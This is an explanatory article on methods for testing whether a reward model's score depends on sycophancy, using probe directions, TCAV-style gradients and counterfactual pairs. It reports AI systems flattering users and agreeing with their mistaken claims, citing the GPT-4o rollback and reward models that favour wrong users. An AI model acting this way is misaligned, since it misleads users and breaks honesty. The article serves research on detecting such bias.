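# Testing whether reward models score responses by a named property such as sycophancy

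## Reward models, sycophancy and directions in activation space

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people prefer, so some papers call it a preference model. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training makes the policy more likely to do whatever raises the score, so if agreeing with a mistaken user raises it, the policy learns to do that. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a reward model's score depends on a named property such as sycophancy. They find a direction in the network's activations (its internal numbers) that represents the property, and measure how the score changes along that direction.

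### Training on pairs of responses

The training data are comparisons: a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one an annotator chose. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give A a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If A leads by 3 and the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.05 and the network barely changes. If the annotator chose B instead, the loss is about 3.05 and training adjusts the scores about twenty times as strongly.

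This procedure does not record why the annotator chose one answer over the other. If annotators choose long answers, or answers that agree with them, even slightly more often, then scoring such answers higher reduces the loss.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no prediction. For example, the formula gives an 88% chance that the first response is preferred whether the two scores are 7 and 5 or −1 and −3. So if an answer to a cooking question scores 7 and an answer to a tax question scores −1, that is no reason to think the cooking answer is better, because training never compared the two.

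This matters for testing sycophancy because adding the user's opinion to a prompt creates a different prompt, with its own arbitrary offset. A higher score for an agreeing response after the addition therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model favors agreement. A sound test measures the gap between the scores of two responses under the prompt with the opinion, and checks whether it differs from the gap between the same responses under the prompt without it.

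### Sycophancy and what resembles it

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters insincerely to gain favour. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this meaning assumes a person with motives. Research on language models mostly drops the motive and looks at the output. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the definition that has become popular comes from Sharma and colleagues, who define sycophancy as a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

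Take a user who asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest, and adds "I'm pretty sure it's still 100 °C." The true figure is about 70 °C. A candid answer is "About 70 °C. The air pressure up there is roughly a third of what it is at sea level, so water boils sooner." A sycophantic answer is "Yes, 100 °C. Water boils at 100 °C wherever you are." Other replies share some surface features with the sycophantic one:

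| User's claim | Reply | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | "Yes, 100 °C." | Regressive sycophancy |
| 100 °C | "You clearly have a head for physics. It's about 70 °C." | Flattery without agreement |
| 100 °C | "You may know better than I do, but I make it about 70 °C." | Deference without agreement |
| 100 °C | "Thanks for asking. It's actually about 70 °C." | Politeness |
| 70 °C | "Yes, about 70 °C." | Justified agreement, or progressive sycophancy |

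*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) explicitly distinguishes flattery, which concerns how highly a reply rates the user or the user's work, from agreement, which concerns whether the reply adopts the user's position. Politeness concerns manner, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) treats it as something that can look like sycophancy and still do good. Deference is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean a tone that grants the user standing, as in the table, or treating the user as the better authority on the facts, which is one possible cause of sycophantic agreement.

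Experts disagree about which behaviours count as sycophantic. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The researchers rated switching from a correct to an incorrect answer under pushback as the most sycophantic. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The averages were reliable, but individual experts disagreed a good deal. Benchmarks also disagree. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark built on factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one built on social validation and advice.

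A user who objects to an answer may offer real evidence, and changing the answer is then a rational update, as Atwell and colleagues argue in *BASIL* (2025). Counting changed answers therefore does not distinguish sycophancy from rational updating.

The terms regressive and progressive sycophancy come from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models by challenging their first answer with a rebuttal. Agreeing with the user is regressive if the user is wrong and progressive if the user is right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied the terms to reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Reward models give no first answer to challenge, so they wrote a suggested answer into the user's message and recorded how often the scores favoured it. They kept only questions on which the correct option had the highest score without any suggestion, so that reasonable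 uncertainty could not explain agreement with a wrong user. On these questions the ideal rates are 0% regressive and 100% progressive, and all five reward models they tested had regressive rates above 0%.

"Progressive sycophancy" is an odd name for behaviour that a reward model should favour, and Ye and colleagues class a switch from a wrong answer to a right one as non-sycophantic. But the category is necessary as a control. If the score rises with agreement whether the user is right or wrong, it depends on agreement, but if it rises only when the user is right, it may depend only on correctness.

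### Why the score is worth testing

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling back an update to GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its rollout. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem largely to the reward. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update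 anyway. OpenAI was diagnosing its own mistake and published no measurements of the reward signals, so its account doesn't establish how much each change contributed. The case still shows why a developer would want to examine a reward before training a model on it.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from rewards. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides direct evidence that a reward model can increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues sampled many responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting with the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 gave more sycophantic responses than selecting with a version built to be non-sycophantic.

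However, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open language models at every stage of training, using three benchmarks. After instruction tuning, but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This seriously challenges the usual view that preference training causes sycophancy. But all three models were trained with DPO or a related method, APO, which train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The finding therefore applies to preference data, and only indirectly to training a policy to maximize a reward model's score.

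### Layers, activations and probe directions

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. The network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each, typically a few thousand numbers long in a model of 8 billion parameters. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. At the last layer, the activation of the last token can carry information about the whole prompt and response. A language model would use it to predict the next token. The reward model has a reward head in that place, which is usually a single weight vector w, and the score is the product of the two, as Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, set it out:

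$$r = w \cdot h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots$$

where h is the final activation.

A probe is a simple classifier on activations. To build one for sycophancy, a researcher collects sycophantic and non-sycophantic texts, runs them through the reward model, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. Researchers commonly use two methods to turn these activations into a direction.

Logistic regression fits a weight vector β and a constant b so that sigmoid(β · h + b) predicts whether a text has the property. Dividing β by its length gives the probe direction. The alternative is to subtract averages:

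$$p = \text{normalize}\left(\text{mean of } h \text{ with the property} - \text{mean of } h \text{ without it}\right)$$

Fein and colleagues compute this difference of means from the last token's activation just before the reward head. They chose this method because it was the strongest at detecting concepts in an earlier benchmark, AxBench.

The difference of means and logistic regression can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a reward model favours a property, even when both directions are computed from the same texts. Logistic regression gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group, since these help little in telling the groups apart, while the difference of means ignores that variation. Suppose the property shifts two coordinates by 1 each, and their variances within each group are 1 and 9. The difference of means points along (0.71, 0.71). If the noise is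 Gaussian and independent across the coordinates, logistic regression on a large sample gives a direction close to (0.99, 0.11). Now let the reward head be w = (−1, 2). A unit step along the first direction raises the score by 0.71, and a unit step along the second lowers it by 0.77.

The choice of texts matters at least as much. If the sycophantic examples happen to be longer, or answer different questions, the direction also reflects length or subject matter. Using different questions also brings back the arbitrary offset between prompts, which training did not constrain. The standard remedy is to use counterfactual pairs, two texts meant to differ only in the property being tested. For a length probe, Fein and colleagues paired a concise correct answer with a wordy correct answer to the same question. To find a sycophancy direction in language models, Yang and colleagues used 450 multiple-choice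 items, each with a biography of a user who states an opinion. They completed each item in two ways that differed in a single token, the letter of the option that agreed or disagreed with the user.

Even clean pairs yield a direction only for the behaviour they contain, so a probe made from fulsome compliments detects praise rather than sycophancy in general. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise lie along separate directions in language models. They used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and recording how the output changes, to increase or decrease either behaviour without changing the other.

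### Encoded and used

If a probe can read a property from a reward model's activations, the property is encoded there, but the score may not depend on it. The model uses the property if changing it changes the score.

A simple reward model could have a final activation of just two numbers. The first is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and the second is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward head is w = (0, 2), correct responses score 2 and wrong ones score 0, regardless of length. A probe for length would be right every time, even though length has no effect on the score.

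The same is true of real models, whose final activations have thousands of dimensions. A linear reward head's score depends only on the activation's component along w. The underlying language model encoded a great deal about grammar, topic and tone before the reward head was attached, and much of this may remain in the activations without affecting the score. So high probe accuracy on sycophancy is weak evidence that a reward model rewards it.

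Some researchers try to design reward models that encode a property without using it to score responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the activation into two parts and connects the reward head to only one of them. The other part is meant to hold attributes such as length and sycophantic phrasing. A further component must reconstruct the original activation from both parts, which discourages the network from discarding these attributes. If training succeeds, length stays encoded but does not affect the reward. The split alone does not guarantee this, because information about length can still leak into the part that the reward head receives.

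Probe accuracy would be much the same whether or not such a leak had occurred. To tell whether one has occurred, a researcher has to either change the text or the activation and record the new score, or compute how fast the score changes as the activation moves along the probe direction.

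## How the directional sensitivity test works

If a reward model's score depends on sycophancy, moving an activation a short way along a sycophancy direction should change the score. The directional sensitivity, S, is the rate of that change. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measurement for image classifiers under the name Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To use it on a reward model, a researcher replaces the classifier's output with the score and chooses a layer, a token and a unit of measurement, each of which can change the result.

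### The original test on image classifiers

An image classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each of its classes and outputs the class with the highest logit. Kim and colleagues wanted to measure how much the zebra logit depends on stripes. "Striped" was not one of the classes, so they defined it by example, with one set of pictures of striped things and another of random pictures. In some experiments they used only about 30 images from a search engine.

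They ran both sets through the network, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to it that points towards the striped examples. Scaling this vector to length 1 gives the probe direction v. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the original code fits a linear support vector machine by default, and describes the difference of means as a simpler way to obtain v.

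Let h be the activation for a picture x at the chosen layer, and let g(h) be the zebra logit that the remaining layers compute from it. Then

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g(h + \varepsilon v) - g(h)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g(h) \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇g(h) gives the rate at which the logit changes as each coordinate of h increases. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the whole gradient. The dot product of the gradient with v is S. If S is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for this picture.

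The TCAV score summarises S over all the pictures of one class:

$$\text{sign fraction} = \frac{\text{number of examples with } S > 0}{\text{number of examples}}$$

If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the sign fraction is 0.9. This fraction ignores the size of each S, and Kim and colleagues note that a different metric could take size into account. They also refit v against many random sets to check that the result isn't due to one particular set.

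Besides using random comparison sets, Kim and colleagues fitted directions between related concepts, such as striped textures against dotted and meshed ones. A test for sycophancy should likewise compare sycophantic replies with candid ones, because a direction fitted against random text would also reflect conversational English, the presence of a question and many other differences. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in a skin cancer classification task that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what v represents.

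### From a class logit to a reward score

A reward model has a single output, so the score r takes the place of the logit:

$$S(x) = \nabla r(h) \cdot v$$

Here x is a prompt with a response, and h is its activation at the chosen layer and token.

Researchers have published the parts of this test, mostly for other purposes. *CEBaB* (2022) adapts TCAV from images to text models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines the same derivative for any single-number output, such as "a class logit or a preference margin". It uses such measures to reduce language models' dependence on sycophancy during DPO training, where the preference margin is the amount by which the model favours the chosen reply over the rejected one. It does not test a finished reward model. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) fits directions for properties such as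 agreement in two finished reward models, but it measures the angle between v and the reward head and the effect of steering, rather than a gradient.

Applying TCAV's derivative to a standalone reward model is therefore an adaptation. TCAV's results on image classifiers are only indirect evidence that it works.

TCAV computes the sign fraction over one class, but a reward model has no classes, so the researcher has to choose which responses to test. For sycophancy, the obvious choice is replies to users who state an opinion, with separate groups for users who are right and users who are wrong. These replies should not be among the texts used to compute v. Those texts should be pairs of responses to the same prompt, so that S does not include the arbitrary offset between prompts.

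S is easy to confuse with a projection, which also uses v. Yang and colleagues scored training texts for sycophancy by averaging the activations over the assistant's tokens, subtracting a reference value and taking the dot product with v. This projection measures how strongly a text activates the direction. It contains no information about the reward, and a text with a very high projection can have an S of zero.

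### A worked example with a linear head

Take a reward head that receives an activation of three numbers and has the weights w = (0.5, 2, −1). Suppose the sycophancy direction at that point is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The score is w · h plus a constant, so its gradient is w for every response, and

$$S = w \cdot v = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 + (-1) \times 0 = 1.9$$

A step of length 1 along v raises the score by 1.9. But that length is arbitrary, and real sycophantic and candid replies may be much closer together. A more natural unit is the average of h · v over the sycophantic replies minus its average over the candid ones. If this gap is 0.5, the predicted effect of sycophancy on the score is 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.95 turns an even comparison into a 72% preference for the sycophantic reply.

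If v is a difference of means, a researcher can get this number more simply. The two group means differ by 0.5v = (0.3, 0.4, 0), whose dot product with w is 0.95. This equals the difference between the groups' average scores, so the researcher could score the texts and subtract the group averages without looking at any activations. At a linear head, the direction is useful only on other texts, where it separates the part of a score difference that lies along v from the rest.

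With a logistic regression probe, the prediction can have the wrong sign, because the direction that best separates the groups may not be the one in which activations move when the property changes. In the earlier example of two coordinates, the difference of means had an S of 0.71 and a gap of 1.41, so it correctly predicts that the average score rises by 1. Logistic regression had an S of −0.77 and a gap of 1.10, so it predicts a fall of 0.85.

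Fel and colleagues draw the same distinction. They trained a classifier on pictures of birds whose background always matched the type of bird, and penalised its dependence on the background. Accuracy on the worst group of test pictures was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with a logistic probe. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also found that TCAV scores based on classifier weights could understate a model's dependence on a concept, in tests on synthetic pictures of birds. Both results concern images, but the reason for them is geometric and applies equally to a reward model.

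The linear example also shows a serious weakness of the sign fraction, which ignores the size of the effect. S is the same for every response, so the sign fraction must be 1 if w · v is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the weights change to w = (0.5, −0.37, −1), S falls to 0.004. The predicted rise for a gap of 0.5 is then only 0.002, which would move an even comparison to 50.05%, but the sign fraction is still 1. Half of all random directions would also give 1, and the rest would give 0. A single direction at a linear head can therefore never produce a sign fraction near 0.5, the value that *Navigating Neural Space* treats as indicating minimal influence.

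A constant S is the same whether the user is right or wrong, so it also cannot distinguish regressive from progressive sycophancy, and the researcher has to fit a separate direction for each. Suppose that agreement adds 0.4 to the score and correctness adds 1.6. When the user is wrong, the agreeing reply is incorrect, so the difference between its score and that of a disagreeing reply is 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2. When the user is right, the difference is 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0. A direction fitted only to cases where the user is wrong would have a negative S, even though agreement itself raises the score. Averaging the two differences cancels the effect of correctness and gives 0.4, the effect of agreement.

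Some reward models have no single weight vector w. ArmoRM, one of the models Nadaf studied, computes 19 scores and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt. For some analyses, Nadaf approximates w with the average of the 19 weight vectors. Taking the gradient of the final score avoids this approximation because the gradient includes the effect of the mixing weights for each prompt. S then varies from prompt to prompt, even at the last layer.

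### The final normalisation layer

The example assumed that h goes straight into the reward head. In most models a normalisation layer comes in between. Llama models, on which developers have built many open reward models, use RMS normalisation. It divides the activation by its root-mean-square size ρ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant called a gain. If u is the reward head with each weight multiplied by the matching gain, and d is the number of coordinates, then

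$$r = \frac{u \cdot h}{\rho} + b, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}{d}}$$

A step along v changes u · h, but it also changes ρ. Differentiating both gives

$$S = \frac{u \cdot v}{\rho} - \frac{(u \cdot h)(h \cdot v)}{d\rho^3}$$

The term (u · v)/ρ is the linear result divided by the scale. If the activation is twice as large, a fixed-length step is half as large relative to it, so S halves.

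The subtracted term accounts for the change in scale. When v points partly in the same direction as h, a step along v makes the activation longer. The normalisation layer then divides by a larger ρ, which shrinks every contribution to the score, including those unrelated to sycophancy. If u · h is positive, this lowers the score. If v is perpendicular to h, then h · v = 0 and the subtracted term is zero. If v points exactly along h, the two terms cancel and S is zero, because normalisation removes any change in length.

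With the same numbers as before, u = (0.5, 2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the formula gives different results for different responses:

| Activation h | ρ | (u · v)/ρ | Subtracted term | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.53 | −0.06 |

The activations (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) receive the same score, but their values of S differ by a factor of two. At (1, 2, 0), S has the opposite sign. The sign fraction can therefore fall between 0 and 1 in a model with a normalisation layer.

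In a real model the subtracted term may be small. Its size relative to (u · v)/ρ is cos(u, h) × cos(v, h) / cos(u, v), where cos is the cosine between two vectors. If those cosines are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the subtracted term is about 3% of (u · v)/ρ. It becomes relatively large when v is nearly perpendicular to the reward head but overlaps strongly with h. Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of w when comparing directions with the reward head, but keeps it when computing scores. The cosine between v and w is therefore not a substitute for S if v comes from activations before the normalisation layer.

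Alternatively, the researcher can fit v to activations after the normalisation layer. S is then exactly w · v and is again the same for every response.

### Choosing a layer

At an earlier layer, the gradient depends on everything the model computes afterwards. Fel and colleagues write out the calculation for a simple network of ReLU layers, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each layer's weights multiply the direction v in turn, and wherever the current text has produced a zero, the matching coordinate of the result also becomes zero. S is the dot product of the final result with the final weights. Different texts produce zeros in different places, so the same v can raise the score of one response and lower that of another. Automatic differentiation handles transformers in the same way, although they are more complicated.

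Earlier layers are more informative than the last one. At the last layer, the head is linear, so the sensitivity S along any single direction is the same whether the user is right or wrong. At earlier layers, S can differ between the two cases. But if the researcher measures too early, the network may not yet have computed whether the response agrees with the user, and a small S would be little evidence that agreement doesn't affect the reward.

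Nicolson and colleagues showed that concept vectors from different layers generally affect the rest of the network differently, even when they come from the same examples. They recommend testing several layers. Fel and colleagues compared sycophancy directions for a language model at the layer where steering with each direction changed the model's behaviour most. They applied their training penalty after block 17 of 32.

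Raw values of S can't be compared across layers, because activations are larger at some layers than at others. Multiplying S by the gap at the same layer corrects for this. At block 17, Fel and colleagues measured a gap of 3.7 between replies that gave in to the user and replies that held firm, so an S of 0.2 there would predict a change of 0.74 in the output.

### Last token or all response tokens

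The reward head reads only the last token, so at the final layer the gradient for every other token is zero. Nadaf measures at the last token in that layer, which is convenient for fitting v. The last token is usually the same end marker in every text, so differences between its activations cannot come from the token itself.

At earlier layers, information from the whole response is still spread across its tokens. A step at the last token alone misses whatever the later layers will collect from the others. The researcher can instead move every response token along v at once and add up the results:

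$$S_{\text{all}} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} r \cdot v$$

where h_t is the activation of response token t. The matching direction comes from activations averaged over the response, as in the work of Fel and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. The formula needs a sum and not an average. Moving every token by 0.5 moves their average by 0.5, so the sum multiplied by the gap between group averages predicts the change in score. In a response of 200 tokens, averaging the gradients would understate the effect by a factor of 200.

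Averaging over tokens can also make the direction reflect the answer itself. When Fel and colleagues checked whether sycophancy was still readable after training, they used only the tokens before the answer letter, which included phrases such as "I apologize for the mistake."

### Score or preference probability

A researcher could also differentiate P, the predicted probability that response A beats response B. If only A's activation moves, the derivative is

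$$\nabla P \cdot v = P(1 - P) \times S$$

The factor P(1 − P) is largest when the two responses score equally and shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. With S = 1.9, the derivative is 0.475 when the scores are equal but 0.086 when A's score is 3 higher. The score depends equally on sycophancy in both cases. The derivative is smaller in the second case only because other qualities of the responses have already made the outcome nearly certain.

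The score is therefore the better choice, and it is also the quantity that reinforcement learning raises. Because P(1 − P) is always positive, using the probability instead would leave the sign fraction unchanged, but it would give close comparisons more weight in an average over examples. If a probability is easier to interpret, the researcher can compute P before and after the predicted change in score at the end. *CEBaB* compared TCAV, which used gradients of logits, with measured changes in probability, so it rescaled S with the tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1.

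Moving both responses along v at once would not measure how strongly the score depends on sycophancy. The derivative would be P(1 − P) times the difference between the two responses' sensitivities, which is zero for a linear head even if the score depends strongly on sycophancy.

### Sign fraction or average size

When S varies between responses, its average can have the opposite sign from most of its values. Suppose S is 0.1 for 90 responses and −2 for the other 10. The sign fraction is 0.9, which suggests that the score rises with sycophancy, but the average is −0.11. Neither number describes the model adequately, so the researcher should look at the full spread of S and find out what the 10 responses have in common.

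If only one number can be reported, the average S multiplied by the gap is usually more useful than the sign fraction, because it is in units of reward. *CEBaB* also reports S itself instead of counting signs. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) argues that counting each example as 0 or 1 treats a tiny S as being as certain as a large one, and can give the sign fraction a large variance.

The predicted effect still has to be interpreted on the model's score scale. For a model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, score differences convert directly into probabilities. Other models use different scales, and Nadaf found that typical score differences in one open reward model were roughly a hundred times those in another. Dividing the predicted effect by the model's average score difference between chosen and rejected responses makes effects comparable across such models.

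Fel and colleagues also use a measure called Gradient × Input, which multiplies S by the response's own projection, h · v. For a linear head, this is exactly how much the response's score would fall if the researcher removed its component along v. The measure's baseline is zero rather than a typical candid reply. If the average projections are 10.5 for sycophantic replies and 10 for candid ones, and S is 1.9, Gradient × Input gives 19.95 and 19. These values make the direction look very important, but the difference between the groups is only 0.95.

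### Judges that generate a verdict

Some developers use a language model as a judge. It receives a prompt with two responses and generates a verdict, such as the letter A or B. This kind of judge has no reward head, so the researcher needs another number to differentiate. The natural substitute is the margin between the two logits at the point where the verdict appears:

$$m = \text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B)$$

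The sigmoid of the margin m is the probability of A, given that the verdict is either A or B. So m plays the same role as r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula.

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a similar margin to study sycophancy in language models' own answers. It compares the logits of the option that conforms to the user's stated belief and the option that does not, which gives a differentiable margin. It then subtracts the margin for the same question without the stated belief to remove the model's existing preference between the options. Applying the margin to a judge is a further adaptation.

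Choosing the token is harder when the model is a judge that compares two responses. The activation at the verdict token represents both responses, so shifting it along a direction fitted to single responses does not determine which one it represents as more sycophantic. The researcher can shift the activations only at response A's tokens, or fit v to comparisons in which either A or B is the sycophantic response. Running each comparison in both orders helps cancel any preference for the response that comes first.

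If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the gradient covers only part of the effect. It measures how the final letter would change with the reasoning held fixed, but a more sycophantic response might also have led the judge to write different reasoning.

### The procedure

The test for a reward model with a numerical score has the following steps. Steps 2 to 4 follow published practice for other kinds of model, and the other steps adapt that practice to rewards.

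1. Write counterfactual pairs. Each prompt contains a user's opinion, and each pair has one reply that agrees with it and one that does not, matched for length and tone. Include equal numbers of users who are right and users who are wrong, and set some prompts aside for testing.
2. Run the pairs through the reward model and record the activations at several layers, either at the last token or averaged over the response.
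3. At each layer, subtract the mean activation of the candid replies from that of the sycophantic ones. The length of this difference is the gap, and dividing the difference by its length gives v. Do this separately for users who are right and users who are wrong, and average the two differences to get a direction for agreement.
4. For each test response, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, and take its dot product with v. If v came from averaged activations, add up the results over all response tokens.
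5. Check a few values by taking a small real step in each direction and dividing the change in score by the distance between the two points. Use 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format in which Nadaf ran both reward models rounds scores between 8 and 16 to the nearest 0.0625, which would hide a small change. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) replaces the gradient with a finite step altogether, which also helps where the score levels off or two properties interact.
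6. Multiply S by the gap to get the predicted change in score, and compare it with the typical difference between chosen and rejected responses.
7. Report the average, the spread and the sign fraction for each layer, separately for users who are right and users who are wrong.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with random directions of the same length, using the same gap, to find out how large an effect arises by chance.

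## Where a gradient gives the wrong answer in a nonlinear model

The directional sensitivity S is the slope of the score at one activation. A researcher usually wants to know how much the score would change if a reply became sycophantic or stopped being so. At a linear head, the slope is the same everywhere, so the change in the score is S times the size of the change in the activation. Elsewhere in the network the slope varies, and S can give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for the effect.

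The final normalisation layer alone can cause this. In the earlier example with u = (0.5, 2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (1, 2, 0) had an S of −0.06. Its projection on v is 2.2, so the gradient predicts that removing its component along v will raise the score by about 0.14. But removing it leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 0), and the score falls from 3.49 to 1.39. This case is extreme because the activation has only three coordinates, and the removal shrinks it by more than 80%. In a model with thousands of coordinates, the scale would usually change far less. But earlier layers contain other nonlinear functions, and each can also make the gradient's prediction wrong.

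In these simplified examples, the number a is the activation's position along v. A typical candid reply has a = 0, and a rises as the reply becomes more sycophantic. With the rest of the activation fixed, the score is a function r(a), and S is its slope.

### Saturation

Suppose a reward model's score is r = 4 × tanh(a), where a is the reply's sycophancy and nothing else affects the score. The tanh function is steep near zero and levels off at 1. A strongly sycophantic reply with a = 3 scores 3.98, and the slope there is 0.04. The gradient therefore predicts that making the reply candid (a = 0) would lower the score by only 0.12, but it would actually lower it by 3.98.

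Starting from the candid reply gives the opposite error. The slope at a = 0 is 4, so extrapolating over a step of 3 gives an increase of 12, three times the true amount. The sign fraction is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal either error. Measuring S on both replies in each counterfactual pair does reveal the nonlinearity, because the slope is 4 on one reply and 0.04 on the other, and a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

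Transformers saturate in a similar way. Attention gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much information the model takes from it. If only one token's relevance varies, its weight is a sigmoid of that relevance. At a relevance of 5, the weight is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066. Lowering the relevance to −1 cuts the weight by 0.72, but the gradient predicts a cut of only 0.04.

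### Curvature

A score can also rise and then fall. Suppose r = a − a², as might happen if annotators liked a slightly deferential tone but disliked grovelling. The slope at a = 0 is 1, so the gradient predicts that a step of 2 will raise the score by 2, but the step lowers it by 2. If every test reply is candid, S is positive for all of them, and both the average and the sign fraction suggest that the model rewards sycophancy.

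The gradient is still accurate for small steps. A step of 0.25 raises the score by 0.19, and the score peaks at a = 0.5. This local slope is informative for reinforcement learning, because training would push a policy that now writes candid replies towards mild deference but no further. The full step determines whether the model scores a strongly sycophantic reply above a candid one. It is therefore worth recording the score after steps of several sizes, such as half a gap, one gap and two gaps.

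### Interaction with the context

The effect of agreement may depend on something else in the prompt, such as whether the user is right. Let a now run from −1 for disagreement to +1 for agreement, and let the score be r = c × a, where c is +1 if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong. Then S = c for every prompt. If half the users are right, S averages 0 and the sign fraction is 0.5, as expected for an irrelevant property, even though the score for any given prompt depends entirely on whether the reply agrees.

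This reward model is a good one. It gives +1 to every correct reply and −1 to every incorrect one, so an average of 0 correctly indicates that it has no general preference for agreement. But we would get the same two numbers if c were +1 for users who claim to be experts and −1 for everyone else, which would be a serious fault. Splitting the examples by context is the only way to tell these models apart.

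Larger steps don't help here. A step of 1 raises the score by 1 for half the examples and lowers it by 1 for the other half, so the average is still zero. The average absolute value of S is a better warning, since here it is 1. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) averages absolute values for this reason when combining gradient estimates from many prompts. But because absolute values can't cancel, even a random direction gives an average above zero, so the result means little unless it is compared with the average for random directions.

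Splitting the examples into groups makes each group's average less precise. If S has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the standard error of its average is 0.07 for a group of 200 examples but 0.32 for a group of 10. A researcher who tries 20 irrelevant splits should also expect about one to pass a 5% significance test by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the most important splits in advance, starting with whether the user is right.

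### Redundancy

A model may register agreement in two places. Let p represent a reply's opening "Yes" and q its restatement of the user's claim, and suppose that a later layer caps their sum:

$$r = 2 \times \min(1,\; p + q)$$

A reply with both features has p = q = 1 and scores 2. The sum is well above the cap, so the slope is zero for p, for q and for both together.

A finite step on one feature also fails to reveal the effect. Setting p to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the score stays at 2, and it falls to 0 only when both features are set to 0. If v comes from replies that contain both features, it will include both, and a large enough step along it will reveal the effect. If v comes only from replies that open with "Yes", removing it doesn't change the score, which is one way removing a sycophancy direction can fail to remove sycophancy.

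*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies reporting that circuits and features can be redundant. Searching for redundancy systematically requires many tests, because 100 candidate directions form 4,950 pairs, and there may be more than two copies.

### When the property is not a straight direction

All these examples assume that some direction v represents sycophancy, but an early layer may have no such direction. Suppose a layer represents only the user's answer x and the reply's answer y, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. Agreement is the product x × y. The agreeing replies lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the disagreeing ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

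Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight boundary separates them. If the later layers compute r = 3xy, the score depends only on agreement, but the test has no direction along which to measure that dependence. On real data, a probe would still return a direction, fitted to noise or to an incidental difference between the groups.

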